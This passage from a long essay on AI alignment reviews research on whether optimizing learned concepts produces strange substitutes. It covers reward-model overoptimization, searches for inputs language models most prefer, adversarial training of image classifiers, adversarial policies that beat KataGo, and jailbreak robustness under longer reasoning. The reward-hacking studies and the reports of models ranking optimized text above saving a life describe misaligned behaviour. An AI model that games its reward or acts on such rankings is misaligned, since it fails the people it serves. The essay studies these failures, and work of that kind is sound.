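where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The reasoning is fairly simple. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and picking it costs about log N in KL divergence, so the gain grows as √K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about the rest. Nobody can reliably do better than the best of those 2M, however large K is.

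The formula fitted the peaks well for every proxy size, although log M without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40%, according to the formula. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow only about as fast as log M. They fitted the height of the peak but not the shape of the decline after it, so their results support only part of Gao's account.

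Their theory also describes a proxy that would not suffer from overoptimization. It gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons, and gives any answer that nobody compared the average score. The answers this proxy selects are, on average, as good as their scores, so the gain levels off but never reverses with more optimization. Real networks extrapolate instead, and can give an unfamiliar answer a higher score than any familiar one. If an AI's concept of a person gave unfamiliar objects only an average score, the AI would have no reason to prefer them to people.

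Ensembles are a practical step in this direction. Developers train several reward models and use the average or the lowest of their scores, so an answer needs to score well with all of them. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can't remove an error that all its members share. Averaging several image classifiers had likewise failed to stop Nguyen's search.

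Developers have also replaced the single number with a written judgement, in which a language model explains its assessment before giving a score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that stronger reasoning in such judges does not necessarily make them harder to exploit. It describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last. Gao's formula also predicts these diminishing returns if α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting the optimization into k rounds then adds β · d · log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

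The evidence on more capable optimizers is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites Gao's finding that the optimizer's size mattered little, and earlier experiments in which more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward but did worse at the real task. Better reward models have made it safe to optimize further. None of this work has found a reward model that stays accurate under unlimited optimization.

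### Searching for what language models prefer

A reward model scores outputs for developers, and the language model trained on it need not have high scores as its goal. Some researchers have tried to measure what language models themselves prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, reports experiments in which models chose between possible outcomes in many scenarios. The researchers tested whether a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, could account for the choices. If a model prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A, no such function fits. Larger models chose more consistently. This gives some support to the argument's first premise, that an AI ranks outcomes by a score, but the experiments measured the choices models state, not what they would do with real power.

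Optimizing against a model's choices can replace the original object with a different one. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) describes a program that edits pictures so that vision-language models become more likely to choose them, for instance when comparing products. The researchers had to require that the object stay the same, because otherwise the program could swap the product for one the model was more likely to choose.

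In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues searched for the inputs that language models most prefer. They first had each model compare conversations it had just taken part in, and fitted utility functions to the answers. Creative work and kind treatment scored above zero, while threats and attempts to break a model's safety rules scored below it. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a critical review, notes that the researchers collected such answers from 56 models and left open whether the models have conscious experiences.

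The researchers then used reinforcement learning to find text that a model would choose over almost anything else. The text they published for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, lists pleasant things: sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, fresh bread, a cup of tea, good friends and a loved one's hand. It ends with the words "at peace, now, in this moment, enough."

Any reader would recognize this as a description of a happy human life, which counts against the idea that whatever maximizes a learned preference must look alien. But in what the researchers call contrived settings, models chose the optimized text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety also reports that models preferred such scenes, such as a cozy afternoon, to a cure for cancer. People value what these scenes describe, but they wouldn't rank them above saving a life or curing cancer. An AI that acted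 on this ranking could satisfy it by writing a paragraph about laughing children, even if there were no children.

The search for images, by contrast, produced pictures that look to people like fine-grained noise. Ren and his colleagues adjusted the pixels of small pictures directly by gradient descent, much as Simonyan and Nguyen had done with classifiers. The models described the results as kittens and baby pandas, as a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or as a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with deer. The pictures also affected more than the choices used to create them. Fortune (2026) reported that a model shown one of them rated its own wellbeing higher, wrote more cheerfully and was less likely to end the conversation.

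The text and image results probably differ because of how the search was done. A language model under training tends to write readable text, while nothing kept the pixels close to those of a photograph. Feature visualization shows the same contrast with and without a natural-image prior, and the study reproduces it using models' own preferences.

The noise that a model describes as a mother and baby is the closest thing in these experiments to the facsimile that Soares and Yudkowsky predict. But it is still a picture, and the model could not check whether it showed a real baby. Hibbard thought an intelligent mind would notice such a substitute. To test that view, researchers would need to see whether an agent that could investigate what it was looking at would still choose the noise.

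## Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples

Most of the networks so far learned only from ordinary data, so they were never trained to give low scores to inputs built to score highly. Developers can add such inputs to the training data. Nguyen and his colleagues did this with fooling images, but on handwritten digits they could still evolve new images that fooled each retrained network. Other researchers have had more success by generating new adversarial examples against the current network at every step of training. The resulting robust models still classify inputs correctly after deliberately chosen changes up to a stated size, and their high-scoring images often look much more like real examples of the class.

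### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by defining what a robust network should achieve. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L, a number that is large when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. They looked instead for the weights that solve

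min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, E is the average over the data, and S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the loss stays low even with this change. If the final loss is close to zero, almost no change in S can make the network misclassify a picture, but there is no guarantee for changes outside S.

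For S, Mądry and his colleagues chose all changes that alter no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. Nobody can check every such change, so they approximated the worst one with a method called projected gradient descent:

1. The program adds a small random change to the picture.
2. It shifts every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It cuts back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
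4. It repeats the second and third steps several times, then trains the network on the altered picture with the original label.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests whether its gradient-based attack finds nearly the worst change to a picture by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The final losses were all similar. The paper concludes that other attacks that follow the gradient would probably not do much better, though rare and much worse changes could still exist.

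| Pictures | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30% of the full range | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 steps out of 255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The accuracy of an ordinary digit network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a much weaker, one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, training for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs below the 95.2% that ordinary training reached.

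Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss when Mądry and colleagues trained them against the strong attack. Some small networks gave every picture the same label after this training, although they could learn the task from ordinary pictures. Training against the one-step attack with large changes to the pictures did not protect networks from the strong attack, because they learned to recognize the narrow range of pictures that the one-step attack produced. Similarly, Nguyen's retrained ImageNet network had apparently learned the style of its fooling images.

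S should contain only changes that leave the correct label the same, so the developers have to know which changes those are. An attacker who may change each pixel value by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Goodfellow's linear account explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a score. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that many of those changes are patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label, in new photographs as well as in the training set.

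Suppose there are two categories, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number computed from a picture, scaled to average zero. It is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if it stays positively related to the label when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each picture:

E[ min_{δ∈S} y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

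An invented example shows how much a network can gain from such features. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and each of an image's 2,500 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in one category and 0.01 darker in the other, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.25. A single pixel identifies the category only 51.6% of the time. The sum of all the pixels identifies it 97.7% of the time, because the sum is on average 2,500 × 0.01 = 25 to the correct side of its midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2,500 = 12.5. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.02 in the wrong direction, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, the average becomes 2,500 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −25, and the same classifier is right only 2.3% of the time.

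Training against this attacker makes all 2,500 pixels useless as evidence, so the network has to rely on something that small changes cannot reverse, such as a large shape, even if the shape identifies the category less often. This is one way robustness can reduce accuracy.

Ilyas and his colleagues tested their account by training a network on photographs whose labels looked wrong. They altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. A person might see a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these altered photographs still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

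In a harsher version of the experiment, all the images in a given category received the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the pictures would have taught the network the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal categories, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the harsher one.

Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of training set, which kept mainly the features that a robust network used. A network trained on it in the ordinary way was fairly robust, so the data were partly responsible for networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. However, they note that another researcher made adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, so some adversarial examples may simply be errors.

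This changes how to interpret the noise-like images that ordinary classifiers score highly. Some of that noise may be real evidence for the category, accumulated without the object it normally comes with, like the arms on the dumbbells. Training on more photographs of the same kind would not remove it, because the pattern would help classify those too. An AI that learned about people from ordinary data could pick up similar patterns, which might make its concept of people more accurate in everyday cases.

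### Images that robust classifiers score highly

A robust network cannot rely on faint patterns, so a search has to change something larger in the image to raise the network's score. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) maximized individual numbers in the second-to-last layer of such a network, starting from photographs or random noise and using no natural-image prior. Recognizable features appeared, and maximizing the same number produced the same kind of feature from different starting points. Those features also appeared in the real photographs that activated the number most. With an ordinary network, the results looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting picture.

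They also tested what the layer as a whole represents. For an ordinary network, they could alter one photograph almost invisibly until its numbers in that layer nearly matched those of a completely different photograph. For a robust network, the numbers came close only after changes far larger than those used in training, and by then the altered photograph resembled the other one. This held even for pictures of things outside the training categories.

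Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximized the score of whole categories, as Simonyan had done. They measured changes to a picture by their L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Each picture has 150,528 values, so two pictures can be at most √150,528 ≈ 388 apart. The ImageNet classifier had been trained against changes of length 3, which, spread evenly, would move each value by about two of 255 steps.

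To make a picture of a category, the program sampled a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that category. It then adjusted the image in 60 steps to raise the classifier's score for the category, keeping it within a distance of 40 from the starting image. The results were varied and recognizable, and the published examples were chosen at random. The classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

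Two standard measures of quality gave conflicting results for these pictures. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels each picture confidently and the set covers many categories. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. On the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, they scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often make other classifiers more confident too and so inflate the Inception Score.

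Another test on the nine animal categories started from photographs and allowed changes of length up to 300, which covers most of the distance between any two possible pictures. After up to 500 steps, the pictures resembled the target animals. This is good evidence against the view that strong optimization of a learned concept must end in static. It also comes close to what Soares wanted to see, the "maximally face-like image". But the search started from real photographs, so it may have stopped at a nearby peak while a higher one existed elsewhere.

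Robust training also does not correct some kinds of error. Santurkar and her colleagues trained one robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, and it seemed to associate horses with blue sky. Changing a photograph of a zebra to raise the classifier's "horse" score therefore did not properly turn the zebra into a horse. An attacker limited to small changes cannot add or remove a blue sky, which covers a large part of a photograph. Adversarial training thus does little to stop a network from relying on conspicuous features that accompany an object, and it might leave incidental features such as smiling faces in an AI's concept of human flourishing.

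### Small changes that also alter what people see

If robust networks rely on features that people also use, image changes that fool these networks might fool people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine animal labels. They had altered the pictures by searching for changes that would fool either an ordinary network or a robust one. In the main comparisons, these changes had an L2 length of up to 30, while a typical pair of ImageNet photographs is about 130 apart. A change of length 30 moves a typical pixel value by about 20 of 255 steps, which is visible, but random changes of that size do not stop people from recognizing the animal.

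Changes optimized against the ordinary network hardly affected the volunteers. When the changes were optimized against a network trained to resist attacks of length 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. In a second experiment, the changes were optimized toward a particular animal, and volunteers chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect. In follow-up tests like the first experiment, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

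Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "wormholes" because they connect a picture that people see as one thing to a nearby picture that they see as something very different. The search also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, where volunteers chose the target 55% of the time. When the search started from pure noise, they chose it 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. The volunteers had to choose one of nine labels, with no option for "none of these". As in Zhou and Firestone's experiment on fooling images, someone who picked "dog" from the list might not have called the picture a dog without being asked to choose.

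The results still show that robust networks have learned a good deal about human vision. The match is incomplete, since people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to make as many errors. The experiment also raises a difficulty for the prediction about facsimiles. If an AI's concept of a person shared people's perceptual weaknesses as well as their strengths, a search for high scores could produce something that also looks right to people, at least at first glance, whereas an unrecognizable pattern would alert anyone who saw it.

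### Inputs that networks treat as equivalent

Another test looks for different inputs that a network cannot tell apart. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls these inputs "model metamers", after the term in colour research for physically different lights that look the same. To make a model metamer, a program takes a natural picture or sound and searches for another input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer. The network's later layers then respond to both in nearly the same way. If the network ignores the same differences that people ignore, people should recognize the metamer too.

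Metamers from the early layers often passed this test, but most from the deep layers failed. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the experiments covered more than a dozen image networks and a task with 16 categories. Metamers from the deeper layers looked like noise, and volunteers categorized them little better than if they had guessed. The same happened with networks trained to recognize 793 spoken words. Of the remedies that Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training helped most, but even then people recognized the metamers less well than the networks did.

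This seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that matching a robust network's activations yields similar pictures. Part of the difference is probably that the two groups judged success differently, since a picture can resemble its target more than before and still be hard to name. Engstrom's group mainly displayed examples whose resemblance a reader can see, while Feather's group measured how often volunteers could name what a metamer showed.

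Metamers match a score instead of exceeding it, so they do not test the claim that something strange scores higher than a typical instance. They are more relevant to an AI that looks for whatever passes a threshold using the fewest resources. If such an AI had a concept with unrecognizable metamers, it would value a person and a metamer of that person equally, and would keep whichever took fewer resources.

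Some of the mismatch is peculiar to individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes a search that switches between networks every few steps, so the result has to match all of them. With a suitable procedure, this search produced natural-looking, recognizable metamers even for late layers, while searches using a single network did not. An AI that combined several separately learned concepts of a person might therefore be harder to satisfy with noise. However, ensembles of ordinary classifiers had only slowed Nguyen's search, and the reward models in an ensemble still share some errors.

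### High scores near random noise

Santurkar's search started from a blur with the right colours for its category. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until the network's confidence in a category passed 90%. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different degrees of robustness. Researchers measure robustness on CIFAR-10 by robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network still labels correctly when a standard set of attacks may change every pixel value by up to 8 of 255 steps.

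Most of the resulting images looked like noise, even for robust networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognizable. One with 71% produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, but its images of most other categories were unrecognizable. Robust networks typically give the real photographs they classify correctly a confidence of only 60–70%, so some unrecognizable images scored higher than a typical photograph. This supports the argument's third premise for robust networks as well as ordinary ones.

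Salvatore and colleagues also measured how varied these images were. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of a set of images along D perpendicular directions, its effective dimension is

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

A set of images that vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others has an effective dimension of k. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Real photographs of a category had an effective dimension of about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one category had an effective dimension of about 3,060, compared with about 250 for the most robust networks. The dimension was generally lower for more robust networks, and recognizable images appeared only in the categories where it was lowest.

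Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and his colleagues concluded that networks confidently accept exponentially more images than people do. They found the same pattern in CLIP. Images that scored above a high threshold for "a photo of a bedroom" were about as varied as images that did so for a string of random letters, and both sets looked like noise.

Every search began at random noise and stopped as soon as it passed the threshold, so the measurement favoured acceptable images close to noise, and some of their variety came from the starting points. It is weaker evidence about images elsewhere. Santurkar's results and these can both be right, because a network may give high scores both to a patch of noise and to a recognizable horse reached by gradually raising the score of a horse-coloured blur. Neither experiment settles which of the two can score higher.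 A maximizer able to search everywhere would find the higher-scoring one, while a weaker search would end up near its starting point.

### The limits of robust accuracy

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from Mądry's 45.8% to about 75%, while ordinary accuracy on the same photographs is close to 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% with a network trained on 300 million artificial pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The newest networks in the March 2026 study by Salvatore's group were still from 2024, and included Bartoldson's.

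Bartoldson and his colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on data that varied in amount and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Larger networks and more data alone would not solve the problem with a realistic amount of computation. Bartoldson and his colleagues call for better training methods, which could reduce the amount needed.

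They also estimated, from a small study, that people are right only about 90% of the time on the attacked pictures. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. An attacked picture of a horse may no longer look like a horse, but a network that labels it as something else is still marked wrong. The predicted ceiling is therefore partly due to a defect in the test. Even the standard choice of S, which allows changes of at most 8 steps per pixel value, can change the correct label.

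Measured robustness can also be too high, because a test only covers the attacks that somebody tried. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that gives the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. It also combines predictions from several layers, using a rule meant to keep a few layers' wrong predictions from determining the answer. The defence did well in the first tests, and attacks on it changed pictures in ways that looked like the target category. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a later attack adapted to the random noise and the way the defence combines its predictions. That attack removed most of the measured robustness.

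That failure is a warning about the pictures made with robust classifiers, since a better search might expose weaknesses there too.

An optimized image can also look natural without a robust network. Fort and Whitaker got recognizable scenes from CLIP by restricting the search, which left the high scores of noise-like patterns unchanged. Adversarial training changes the scores, so at least some of those patterns lose their advantage. If a restricted search were all that kept an AI near ordinary people as it pursued its own preference, it would have a reason to drop the restriction whenever it expected a higher score without it. A better search would not lead the AI to strange objects if its concept gave them low scores.

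### The argument about squiggles

Yudkowsky and Christiano have long disagreed about whether training can correct a score in this way. In 2018, Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's plan to build a powerful AI out of many copies of a weaker system that had learned to imitate people. He expected the learned function to fit its training targets but keep small irregularities, or "squiggles", that something could exploit. Christiano replied that adversarial examples probably reflect a lack of capacity and data. A network needs to be larger to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to classify most ordinary ones, but he thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

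Zack Davis, a writer on AI alignment, returned to the exchange in the essay "Ironing Out the Squiggles" (2024) and leaned towards Christiano. The experiments on small changes mostly support Christiano's view. Mądry's group found that robustness needs larger networks, and Bartoldson's found that larger networks and more data keep improving it. People also score about 90%, the predicted ceiling, so the remaining errors need not be squiggles. But reaching that ceiling is predicted to take an enormous amount of compute, even for photographs 32 pixels on a side. Christiano's forecast was also about altered versions of natural pictures, and Salvatore's noise images are not close to any natural picture.

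Commenters on Davis's essay objected that adversarial training needs a defined set of attacks (S in Mądry's formula) and a correct label for each attacked example (y). Developers can label altered photographs with little effort, because a dog with slightly changed pixels is still a dog. An agent that rearranges the world has no comparable set of small changes. It might create a society of edited humans, or digitized brains in a simulation, and no existing list covers everything that a superintelligence could build. People also don't agree on whether each of these counts as people living well.

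Davis's side can partly answer that S need not cover everything to be useful. Engstrom's network was trained only against changes of a few units in length, yet it behaved better under changes many times larger. Training against small changes evidently taught it something more general. An AI's concept of a person might likewise improve on cases that its training examples didn't cover. But some noise images still pass a robust network's threshold, so it is hard to predict how far such improvement extends.

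Getting correct labels is the harder problem. Developers could ask people to judge the strange outcomes that a search finds, and retrain the concept on their answers, much as they do with reward models. But people would be judging descriptions or simulations of futures they may not understand, and they might disagree. If they approved of a convincing imitation, adversarial training would make the concept classify that imitation as genuine more reliably.

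Image classifiers already have a simple version of this problem. Every example of a dog in ImageNet is a picture, and the correct label for a picture of a dog is "dog". A perfectly robust classifier would give that label to photographs of living dogs, photographs of stuffed dogs, and artificial images that nobody could tell from either. Its highest-scoring image of a person might look entirely human, and so meet Soares's challenge, without there being an actual person. To learn the difference, a network would need examples that look right but have no person in them, labeled as wrong.

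## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Even the best robust classifiers make mistakes on pictures that people find easy, so their errors might disappear as networks become more capable. Go is a good test of this because Go programs have been stronger than any human for years. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

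### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code. Its creator, David Wu, describes how it learns by playing against itself in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). A neural network reads the position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability to each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Training on the practice games then shifts the value towards their results and the policy towards the moves that KataGo's search preferred.

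The search improves on the network's first impression by looking at possible continuations. Each pass through the following steps is called a visit:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves it has already examined.
2. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network to get a value and a policy.
3. It adds this value to the running average of every move on the line.

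At each point along the line, programs of this type pick the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the policy's probability for that move, n(a) is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits across all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the search reaches its visit limit, the program normally plays the most-visited move.

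Because Q is an average of the network's estimates, search can't fully correct an error that most of those estimates share. Suppose 4,000 of 4,096 visits end in positions that the network wrongly rates as 99% wins, and the other 96 go far enough to reveal the loss and are rated 1%. Q is still about 97%. More visits help once the search finds the opponent's winning line and begins to concentrate on it.

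### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking network to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict its replies, but it could not read the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a superhuman program and learn little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As the attacker began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo use more search.

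The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer rules KataGo used, it got no points for territory that still contained a few stray enemy stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

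Repeating the training against the patched program produced an attacker that also beats KataGo when KataGo searches. This training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows the results against unpatched KataGo. The attacker used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
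| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. More search clearly helps KataGo, but the attacker still won most games against it at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Human amateurs can beat this attacker, so it wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well.

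The weakness involves groups of stones that form a ring. In the games shown on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but misses them. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. A human amateur can avoid the loss by first capturing the small group inside the ring.

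One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, this researcher won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but the attacker was using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. People have done much better, using the ring method to beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai. Several programs therefore share the ring weakness, whereas many of the odd images that fool one classifier don't fool others.

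### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, only 0.08% of its practice games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a per cent did. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The second addressed a possible weakness in KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group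 is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches deeply.

All three programs did well against the original attacker. KataGo with the added positions never lost to it, and the program from the nine rounds beat it and nearly all the later attackers from its own training. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although nobody had trained it against rings. Attackers trained against the finished programs did much better:

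| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last of the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
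| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attacker exploits a different weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from taking a stone back. That rule hardly ever affects a game, so few practice games show the network when it matters. The other attackers all used rings, which differed in size, shape or the stones inside in ways a human player would find unimportant. The networks evidently learned the particular rings they had seen rather than the general idea that a ring can be captured.

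The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but almost none at 4,096. But the nine-round program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many attacks the researchers could train on.

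Tseng and colleagues also proposed a standard called human robustness. A system fails it if, at any point, a person of ordinary skill who took over some decisions without hindsight would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. All of their programs fail it, though KataGo plays far better than people on average. They ruled out convolutional networks as the cause and suspect self-play. A program that only plays copies of itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to attack or defend a ring.

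### Where matters stand in 2026

Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network reduces the ring weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a small convolutional network and a similar one with some transformer layers, both on games between strong human players. They had each play Wang's original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and Tseng's vision transformer had also done well until someone trained one against it.

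Tseng and colleagues recommended training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this idea in a two-player fighting game. Programs trained this way were harder to exploit than one that wasn't, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics. No Go program appears to have withstood a newly trained opponent in a published test.

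KataGo remains extremely strong against people who play normally. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match in Seoul with a two-stone head start. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), most observers had expected Shin to win one game at best. Shin lost the first game and won the third by 11.5 points, and Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but a researcher who was a much weaker player and knew about rings had beaten it years earlier, even after giving it nine stones.

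### Larger language models and longer reasoning

Many language models can now reason for longer before they answer, much as KataGo can search for longer before it moves. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist inputs designed to make them misbehave. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the researchers had not trained them against those attacks. In some important cases, however, more reasoning did not make the models more reliable.

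*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but that it consistently made them less robust when outsiders had access to the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain the results. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. That would fit the Go results, since rings are rare in self-play and KataGo's search was slow to correct its errors about them.

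In both Go and language models, more time to think often reduces exploitable errors, and does so more reliably than increasing model size alone, but it hasn't eliminated them. The language-model studies test whether a model resists hostile input, and none searches for the outcome the model would rate most highly.

### Whose search finds the error

In the Go experiments, an outside opponent with an incentive to find KataGo's mistakes searched for them and learned from the results of real games which ones it could exploit. The argument about an AI's preferences instead requires that the AI's own search find outcomes its learned concept overrates, and that the AI then bring them about.

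Statistics gives good reason to expect this, because selecting the option with the highest estimate also selects for errors that make an option look too good, as it does with reward models. The system doesn't have to detect its errors or have a goal of exploiting them. KataGo does some of this selection itself when it places the stones of the doomed ring while rating its position highly.

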